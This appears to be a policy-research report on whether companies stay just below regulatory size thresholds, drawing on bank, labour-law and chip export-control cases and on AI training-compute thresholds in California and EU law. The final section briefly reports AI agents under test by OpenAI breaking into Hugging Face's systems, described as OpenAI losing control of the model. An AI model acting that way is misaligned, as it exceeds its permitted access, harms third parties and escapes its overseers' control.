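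The estimated cost of the laws was equivalent to a 2.3% variable tax on labour, or about €46,000 a year for a firm with an annual wage bill of €2 million. Because this cost grows with the wage bill, it still matters for firms far above the line. An AI developer's compliance cost is probably closer to a fixed sum, since a safety framework for a training run at ten times the threshold need not cost ten times as much as one for a run at the threshold.

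The French laws also affected firms they did not cover. In a 2013 version of the study, Garicano and colleagues found that workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained. Rules for large AI companies could likewise change the market for their smaller rivals, which is another reason to be careful about using uncovered developers as a comparison group. The estimate of the total damage was much less certain than the estimate of the tax, ranging from below 1% of GDP if wages could fall freely to above 5% if they could not.

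After the financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on US banks with assets above certain thresholds. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, banking groups with more than $50 billion in assets faced stress tests, stricter capital and liquidity requirements, and a duty to write an annual plan for how they would be wound up. Requirements tightened again at $250 billion, and smaller banks were keen to avoid crossing a lower threshold at $10 billion.

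*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher interest rates on loans. The paper also used an event study, which measures how share prices react to news, and the results implied that investors expected higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds.

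The higher rates strengthen the case that these banks chose to grow slowly. If the cause had been weak demand for loans, we would expect them to have cut their rates. A bank limiting its growth to stay below the line would instead raise rates and keep only the most profitable loans. The response may still have been temporary, since Bouwman and colleagues describe it as an attempt to avoid or delay the costs, and a bank that delays will eventually cross the line.

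A change in the thresholds provides better evidence of causation. In 2019, regulators replaced the single category of large banks above $50 billion with four categories, and added a smaller set of requirements at each step. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied the years 2016 to 2023 and found that the change reduced bunching just below the threshold. If the bunching had reflected a natural size for a regional bank, it should have continued after the change. However, the pandemic fell within this period and could also have affected bank growth.

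The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that an asset threshold is objective and transparent, but relying on a single yes-or-no test can create distortionary "cliff" effects. California's AI law has two steps, but a company that already has more than $500 million in revenue takes on both sets of duties at once with its first model above 10^26 FLOP.

Bunching can also help check what companies say about their costs. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated the cost of the Dodd–Frank rules from how many banks stayed below the thresholds. The cost was substantial, but much lower than the banks' estimates. AI developers have a similar incentive to exaggerate when they lobby, so legislators should probably treat their estimates with some suspicion.

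### Designation of GE Capital and MetLife

The Dodd–Frank Act also created a status that officials confer. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, can designate a non-bank financial company whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then supervises the company, which has to meet stricter standards. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists four designated companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. Four companies are too few to analyse as a distribution, so the evidence consists of what each one did and why.

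The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It worried mainly that GE Capital relied heavily on short-term funding, which nervous lenders could quickly withdraw. In April 2015, GE announced that it would sell most of the business and work with regulators to end the designation. By the time the council lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had sold about $272 billion of assets since 2012, more than halved its total assets, and cut its short-term funding from $98 billion to $14 billion (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016).

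GE Capital had already been shrinking for years, so designation may explain less of this reduction than its size suggests. GE (2015) reported that the unit's net investments fell from $538 billion in 2008 to $363 billion at the end of 2014, an average of about $29 billion a year. In 2015, GE planned to cut them to about $90 billion, mostly within 24 months. Sales therefore became several times faster, but GE announced the plan almost two years after the designation.

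GE gave four other reasons for the sale: the business model for finance companies that borrow on wholesale markets had changed, earlier deals suggested that other owners would pay more for the assets than they were worth to GE, market conditions were good, and GE wanted its finance arm to fit its industrial businesses. The designation was not among them, but it may have contributed to the first, since stricter regulation can make such a business less profitable. The Financial Times article *GE Capital succumbs to changing regulatory climate* (Braithwaite, Jopson and Chon, 2015) reported that executives emphasised the high value of the assets to other owners, but described the break-up as part of a reordering of finance that the US government had heavily influenced.

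The designation probably had a clearer effect on how GE Capital shrank than on whether it did. Short-term funding, which the council had singled out, fell by 86%, much faster than total assets. GE Capital's staff began meeting officials in early 2015 to discuss how its plans could reduce the risks. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that the Federal Reserve then delayed some of the new requirements until January 2018. GE Capital could therefore avoid part of the burden of designation just by having a credible plan to lose that status.

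MetLife, an insurer, instead sued in January 2015 to overturn the designation the council had given it in 2014. A year later, with the case still undecided, it announced a plan to separate much of its US retail business. InvestmentNews' *MetLife weighs spinoff of domestic retail business as CEO seeks less oversight* reported that the new company would have about $240 billion in assets and account for 20% of MetLife's operating earnings. Fortune's *Why MetLife Plans to Split Up* (2016) reported that MetLife's shares rose 8% in after-hours trading.

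MetLife's chief executive, Steven Kandarian, said that the risk of higher capital requirements had contributed to the decision, according to the Retirement Income Journal's *MetLife To Let VA Liabilities Go*. This is more direct evidence than anything GE said about its own sale. But MetLife was suing over the designation at the time, so Kandarian had reason to call it costly.

On 30 March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for MetLife in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found that the council had ignored or abandoned two of its own definitions and had failed to consider what designation would cost. According to the law firm Dechert, in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the court reasoned that the council couldn't tell whether designation would do more harm than good without knowing the cost.

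MetLife could now have cancelled the split, but it went ahead. In July it announced that the separated business would be called Brighthouse Financial, and Kandarian talked about greater focus and flexibility (MetLife, 2016). The designation may still have mattered, because the government had already said that it would appeal and the risk of higher capital requirements remained. The designation probably helped to start the plan, but by July MetLife had other reasons to continue.

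An AI developer would find it harder to do what GE Capital did. GE Capital could sell businesses until the council's reasons for designating it no longer applied, but a developer can't sell the part of a trained model that is good at hacking. It could retrain the model, add safeguards or keep it off the market. Going to court is easier to copy if the authority has to explain its decision. A court challenge might be difficult under the classified test in Executive Order 14409, because a developer may not be able to see the standard that its model met.

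### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) had two parts, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- the number of bits per operation, multiplied by the trillions of operations per second, was at least 4,800.

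For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16 × 300 = 4,800. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, would presume that most licence applications should be denied. In practice, companies could no longer sell a chip in China if it met both parts of the test.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a chip could fall outside it, however powerful it was, if its connections to other chips were slow enough. Nvidia's A100 transferred data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reported that a new version for China, the A800, ran at 400. Nvidia later slowed the connections on its more powerful H100 in the same way and called the new version the H800.

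The rule almost certainly caused this change. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022, carrying a Reuters report). The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips programmable to reach 600. The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, before the rule came out or within weeks of it. Nvidia already knew what was coming because officials had restricted the A100 in August. Fortune (2023) reports that the company then had about $400 million in quarterly sales to China at stake.

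Researchers can also compare what Nvidia did in two markets, a comparison they can rarely make with AI laws. It made the A100 for customers elsewhere and, at the same time, a slower version for China. It's hard to think of a reason for this other than the export rule.

The redesign prompted by the rule had much less effect on what Chinese developers could do, because the chip kept most of its usefulness for training. Quartz notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to develop the models that alarmed Wall Street investors in early 2025.

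In October 2023 the bureau announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that it had dropped the transfer rate from the test, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself for a chip to need a licence. Its reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the A800 and H800 now needed licences, along with the A100, the H100 and several other products.

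The bureau also tried to anticipate the next workaround. A company might have split a powerful chip into several weaker ones and sold them together, as the law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains. The new rule therefore had a second limit, based on performance density:

performance density = processing score / chip area in square millimetres

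A chip of 810 square millimetres that scores 4,800 has a density of about 5.93. If a company cuts the design in half, each half scores 2,400 but has the same density. Since the rule also covered smaller chips with a density of 5.92 or more, each half would still need a licence. For chips a little below the main limits, the seller had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. This made the change in requirements at the main limits less abrupt and gave officials early warning of new designs.

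Nvidia adapted again, this time with the H20, L20 and L2. In February 2024, its chief executive Jensen Huang said customers were testing two new chips that needed no licence, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia samples new chips in Chinese market* (2024). These chips had less computing power, so the change hurt Nvidia more than slowing the A800's connections had. Fortune (2024) reports that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage. Some of that fall was presumably temporary, because the replacements had only just begun reaching customers.

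The H20 stayed within the published limits, but in 2025 the US government required licences for it as well. According to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises Nvidia's filings, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, and made only about $50 million in sales under the licences that the government granted. Nvidia's sales now depended on official permission, and redesigning the chip to meet a numerical limit no longer solved the problem.

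In January 2026, the government loosened its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these chips must score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that admit Nvidia's H200 and a rival chip from AMD. President Trump had already announced that he would allow sales of both in exchange for a 25% fee. Officials were therefore writing the rule around existing chips, unlike in 2022, when Nvidia had designed a chip to comply.

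The looser rule doesn't seem to have restored Nvidia's sales in China. The White House adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the H200, according to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. When Nvidia forecast its next quarter in August 2026, it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. A company's response to a legal line can depend on its customers, since a change in US law could not make Chinese customers buy the chips.

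The latest change concerns customers who rent chips instead of importing them. Under a rule the bureau issued on 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give certain foreign companies access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million. The rule applies to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading chips across several buildings.

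This limit applies to much smaller projects than the frontier AI laws do. If 750 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. About 40 countries were already on the list, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The same article reports that the rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which officials had never enforced. The US still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (ETV Bharat, 2026). In 2026, officials also used export-control powers against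 an AI model that its developer had already released, although most of the chip rules still depend on published numbers.

### Would developers respond as strongly as Nvidia did?

Companies have the strongest reason to stay on the less regulated side of a line when they can control the measured quantity precisely, crossing would bring heavy burdens, and stopping short means giving up little. Nvidia's A800 met all three conditions. Training runs meet the first fairly well, but usually not the other two.

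A developer can control training compute more precisely than a bank can control its assets, which move with deposits and market prices. It can stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and record that it did. But a developer that wants to keep improving its model would need to leave some room below California's threshold for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nvidia did not have this problem with the A800, because it could promise that nobody would be able to program the chip to exceed the export limit. Developers have much less control over whether a model meets the classified test in Executive Order 14409.

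Unclear lines can also lead companies that aren't covered to behave as if they were. A commenter on the 2022 chip rule warned that small companies might not understand it and would restrict legitimate trade to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the calculation. A small AI developer that can't tell how regulators will count its reinforcement learning compute might be similarly cautious.

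Chips and models differ most in the cost of crossing a regulatory line. Nvidia's $400 million in quarterly sales is $1.6 billion a year, or 320 times the $5 million compliance cost assumed in the notch model. Sales are not profit, and the $5 million is only an illustration, but the difference would still be big after large corrections to both. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP can still sell its model, unless a designation leads customers to wait for official approval.

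A developer also gives up more than a chipmaker does by staying below a threshold. Nvidia could sell a slower chip in China and the original everywhere else. A developer that wanted to avoid California's threshold would have to limit the compute used to train its model, and so offer a weaker product to customers in every country, unless it paid to train two models. Nvidia reduced the A800's connection speed, but it reduced the H20's computing power, which is much closer to what a developer loses when it trains with less compute.

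Fast growth also makes delay less valuable. A bank growing by 5% a year takes almost six years to grow by a third, so limiting its growth can spare it years of regulation. Frontier training runs grow by a third in about two months, so a developer would have to give up a lot of progress to stay below a fixed threshold for as long as a bank can.

A developer that is close to a threshold and has no plans to go much further could still choose to stay below it. Researchers probably couldn't detect this the way they detected bunching among banks, because there are too few developers to form a smooth distribution. The A800 was easy to recognise as a response to a threshold because it had an odd specification, a separate name and a public explanation from Nvidia. Similar evidence for AI would be a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP, along with a statement, an internal document or a leaked plan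 that gives the threshold as the reason.

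## Whether training runs stop short of the thresholds

Epoch AI's public database of models and their estimated training compute is the obvious place to look for training runs that developers capped to avoid a law. Anyone can download the data as a file, which Epoch AI updates daily (*Data on AI Models*, 2025). But developers rarely publish their compute figures, so most entries near the thresholds are estimates, and some are little better than guesses.

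### Models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The 33 models that Epoch AI puts at or above 10^25 FLOP break down by developer as follows:

| Developer | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Largest estimate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training) |
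| Zhipu AI | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2 and 2.5) |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |

The newest models on this list are from mid-2025, so the total is certainly higher by now. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 on the list have estimates above California's threshold of 10^26, and the Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI also puts Grok 4 above the threshold, as the largest known training run. That makes three named models, and there are probably others that nobody outside the companies can confirm.

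The quality of the estimates varies. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, mostly because the developer disclosed the model's size and the amount of training data. It rates 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, and eight of the speculative ones have no figure. Epoch AI includes those eight because the models seem too capable, and their developers too well equipped, for the compute to have been below 10^25. It also lists 22 models that it believes are below that threshold, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

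When a developer reveals too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the other model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

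Sometimes a judgement call decides which side of a threshold a model is on. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and so presumably took at least as much compute. Estimates also change over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited Epoch AI in April 2025 as listing two public models above 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 came out a month later, so Epoch AI has presumably moved some other model back below that threshold since then.

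With these caveats, the list shows no sign that developers are avoiding the thresholds. In the notch model, a compliance cost of $5 million would lead developers to cut any run planned at 1 to 2.16 times the EU's threshold to below the threshold, leaving a gap in that range. In fact, 11 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate fall in that range. But developers released these models before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so the list mainly shows how training runs were distributed before the law applied.

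There is no cluster just below 10^26 either, since no estimate falls between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. Most of the list predates California's law, but President Biden's executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 from October 2023 to January 2025. The largest estimate for a model released in that period is 5.0 × 10^25, half the threshold. A developer trying to avoid reporting would have had no reason to stop that far below it. xAI released Grok-3, at more than four times the threshold, within a month of the order's revocation, and presumably did much of the training while the order was in force.

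### What forecasters expected

Two forecasts from spring 2025 mainly extrapolate trends from before the laws applied, so they roughly indicate how many models would exceed the thresholds if developers weren't trying to stay below them.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year from investment in chips, the computing power that a dollar buys, and how long runs last. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, and that the number of notable models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or historically important) will grow by 18% a year. It projects about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For the start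 of 2027, a pessimistic scenario for AI investment gives about 10 and an optimistic one about 80.

Kumar and Manning begin with the total amount of compute that companies use for AI. They assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a historical trend of 6.3 and a more cautious estimate of 3.4. They allocate 40% of this compute to training models that developers release, and 30% from 2027. They then divide it among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, they draw models at random in each size range until the compute runs out.

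Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. A smooth curve through Epoch AI's figures gives about 120 models above 10^26 at the same date, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. The counts rise quickly because the thresholds are fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, they expect it would capture only 14 to 16 new models in a typical year.

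In Epoch AI's middle scenario, close to 30 models would exceed 10^26 by December 2026, while the public estimates include three. Many of the missing models may exist without public information about their compute. The laws could also contribute to the difference. Kumar and Manning warn that regulation could make it less attractive to release models above a threshold, in which case their forecast would be too high.

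Avoidance also couldn't explain most of a shortfall this big. In the notch model with a $5 million compliance cost, only runs planned at up to 1.33 times the threshold would shrink. Suppose that the 30 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP:

models in the avoidance range ≈ 30 × log₁₀(1.33) ≈ 3.7

Even if every developer in that range stopped at the threshold, about 26 models would remain above it. Even at a compliance cost of $100 million, which seems far too high, the range would contain only about 13 of the 30 models. If the true number above 10^26 is close to three, something other than avoidance is keeping training runs small.

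### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that these included some of the models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, and thought that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

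McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so the statement is of limited use. Any company that sells small, cheap models alongside its best ones could truthfully say that most of its models are below 10^26. It is more informative that some frontier models were below 10^26 too, but we don't know which ones. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, being above the threshold. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

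In the revised guess, Nesov assumes about half as many chips, and training with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Chips of that generation perform about twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format, so the two changes cut the estimate to about a quarter, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic used and for how long, but not the number format, could still be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

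There is independent evidence that models can improve a lot without a larger main training run. On the same day as McCandlish's statement, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's history of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarises how these losses compare with capability scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, so this doesn't show that total compute stayed flat.

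Most of the evidence besides timing suggests that Anthropic did not deliberately keep its models below 10^26. McCandlish said that some models were well below that threshold. A developer that capped its runs to avoid the law would stop just below it, because any further cut would reduce capability without any legal benefit. The timing is consistent with deliberate avoidance, since 2026 was the first year of California's law.

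If Anthropic has already trained a model above 10^26, it would also gain little by keeping later models below that threshold, because it would avoid only the duties that apply to each new frontier model.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. It would be odd for a company to dodge a threshold and then ask for one that covers more of its own models. However, a company that wants a lower threshold has a reason to publicise how many strong models the current one misses, so a developer with a different policy position might not have disclosed the same thing.

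The move to smaller runs also seems to have begun before California's law. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The article attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a 10^27 run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and believed that OpenAI was disappointed with GPT-4.5 because it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

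A chip shortage is no longer a good explanation for staying below 10^26 FLOP, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,500 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which is about 2% of that capacity. Companies might still prefer to use the compute for serving customers, experiments or reinforcement learning.

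Anthropic had made a smaller disclosure of this kind in March 2025. It said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). That prediction and McCandlish's statement could both be true. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model could use almost three times as much compute and still fall below California's threshold.

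The replies on LessWrong were mostly about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Such agreements are harder to enforce if strong models need less compute. Nobody there suggested that Anthropic had avoided the threshold, but Nesov mentioned that it had voluntarily delayed a larger training run until January 2027. Delays like this also reduce the number of large models, so future researchers could easily mistake a company's own safety policy for an effect of the law.

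### What other developers have published

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, is the closest another leading developer has come to a similar disclosure. It reports the company's pretraining results since GPT-3.5 as log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It doesn't report how much compute each model took, and readers can't work this out from the loss, because better algorithms and more compute both lower it.

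*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for the research group METR and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. OpenAI's base models therefore began to improve much faster about a month after California's law took effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law held back pretraining at OpenAI. But a developer that stayed below the threshold by working harder on its algorithms could produce the same pattern. Toby Ord has also raised the concern that the acceleration might be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers possible but unlikely.

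*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve, notes that labs rarely share this kind of data. Competition is usually the reason, as it is for secrecy about compute. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would have some downside for Anthropic, but thought the issue had become important enough to justify it.

### How a bunching test would work

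Nobody seems to have published a bunching test of AI training runs. Such a test would use the same method as the studies of firms and banks, with models sorted by total training compute on a logarithmic scale. Researchers might leave out models between 0.8 and 1.4 times the threshold when they fit the smooth curve. They should then repeat the test with models from before the law, and at sizes such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP where no law has a threshold. If the same pattern appears in these repeat tests, the law isn't the cause.

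The test would be weak even with perfect data, because there are so few models. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 3.7 of the 30 models should be between 1 and 1.33 times the threshold. If every developer avoided that range, researchers would find no models there. Chance alone would produce an empty range only about 2% of the time, so this would be reasonable evidence of avoidance. But if only half of the developers avoided it, the expected number would be 1.9, and researchers would find an empty range about 16% of the time. Even one model in the range would make the evidence unconvincing, so researchers would miss avoidance on that scale about five times out of six.

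This calculation also overstates how much the data can show, because it treats the models as independent. A few companies train most of them, and each company probably has one policy for all its runs.

Estimation errors make capped runs much harder to detect. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. If a developer stopped a run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below California's threshold, even a confident estimate could be anywhere from about 3.2 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^26. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is nearly eight times as wide as the range in which developers would benefit from avoiding the threshold. Estimates for the three or four models that developers had capped would be scattered among those for almost 30 others.

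More estimates like these would not fully solve this, because some of the errors are systematic. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, it in effect assumes that the developer was about as efficient as the developers of the comparison models. A company that stayed below the threshold by using better algorithms, or by distilling a larger model, would have unusually high scores for its compute, so Epoch AI's method would overestimate the compute and might place the model above the threshold. The method is therefore least reliable for the developers that a bunching test is meant to detect. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on the compute they use when answering, and most frontier models are now reasoning models.

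Rounding could also create false bunching. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, but the exact figure could be slightly above or below the EU's threshold. A model could also cross California's threshold through further training without appearing as a new entry in Epoch AI's data. California adds the compute used for further training to a model's total, whereas Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

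### What disclosure would make it possible

A useful test would need the total compute of models on both sides of the threshold, accurate to within about 10%, with pretraining, reinforcement learning and other later training listed separately. If a law required figures only for models above the threshold, researchers could see a gap just above it but not a cluster of models just below. Ideally, the data would also include models that companies trained but never released.

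Two recent proposals would have developers disclose how they use compute, but neither would reveal whether a particular model's training had stopped just short of 10^26 FLOP. In November 2026, a panel of experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that California make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute among uses. Both disclosures would help outsiders understand how fast AI is advancing.

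Records of planned training runs would probably be more informative than a larger dataset, because even one record showing that a developer cut a run to stay under the threshold would be better evidence than a statistical test on 30 models. A company could avoid most of the competitive harm of publishing such records by showing them to an auditor in confidence. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators would be well placed to ask whether a legal threshold has ever changed the size of a training run.

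## Capable models and serious incidents that the thresholds miss

A law can miss an important model even if the developer did not try to avoid the law, because the developer may have needed less compute than legislators expected. A serious incident involving a model that the law covers can also fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

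### How capable models end up outside the definition

A fixed threshold covers less over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If this amount halved every year, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from January 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 10^25 FLOP after about three years and four months. If it fell to a third each year, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over two years. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that strong models have already begun to fall below California's threshold.

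Developers and users can also add capability after training, by spending more compute each time they use the model. *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass takes only 10^24 for a model that can reason at length or make many attempts. Many attempts help because only one of them has to succeed. If a model finds a working way into a piece of software in 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

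1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

This works best for tasks where success is easy to check, and hacking is one of them.

Adding this compute to the legal total would not fix the problem, because the total would barely change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each would take about 10^18 FLOP, or one six-millionth of the training compute. Those attempts would raise the model's success rate from 2% to 87%. Giving a model tools and a long-term memory can also make it much more useful without more training.

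The third reason is how California's SB 53 is drafted. It uses the 10^26 threshold twice, to decide which companies are frontier developers and which of their models are subject to most of the duties. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a company is covered once it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Its other models don't become frontier models as a result. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models".

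Suppose that a large frontier developer has one model above the threshold and then trains a better one with 9 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Duty under SB 53 | What it applies to | Does it apply to the newer model? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Incidents involving the developer's frontier models | No |
| Publish a transparency report before release | A new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one | No |
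| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Internal use of the developer's frontier models | No |
| Publish a safety framework | The company, but mostly on topics that concern frontier models | Partly, since the topic of securing unreleased model weights is broader |

The California Legislature knew that the law would leave some models out. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The model in the table fits neither description because it is a large company's best model. This case now looks more urgent than the ones the Legislature described.

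### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an unusually automated attack had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew where the attack came from.

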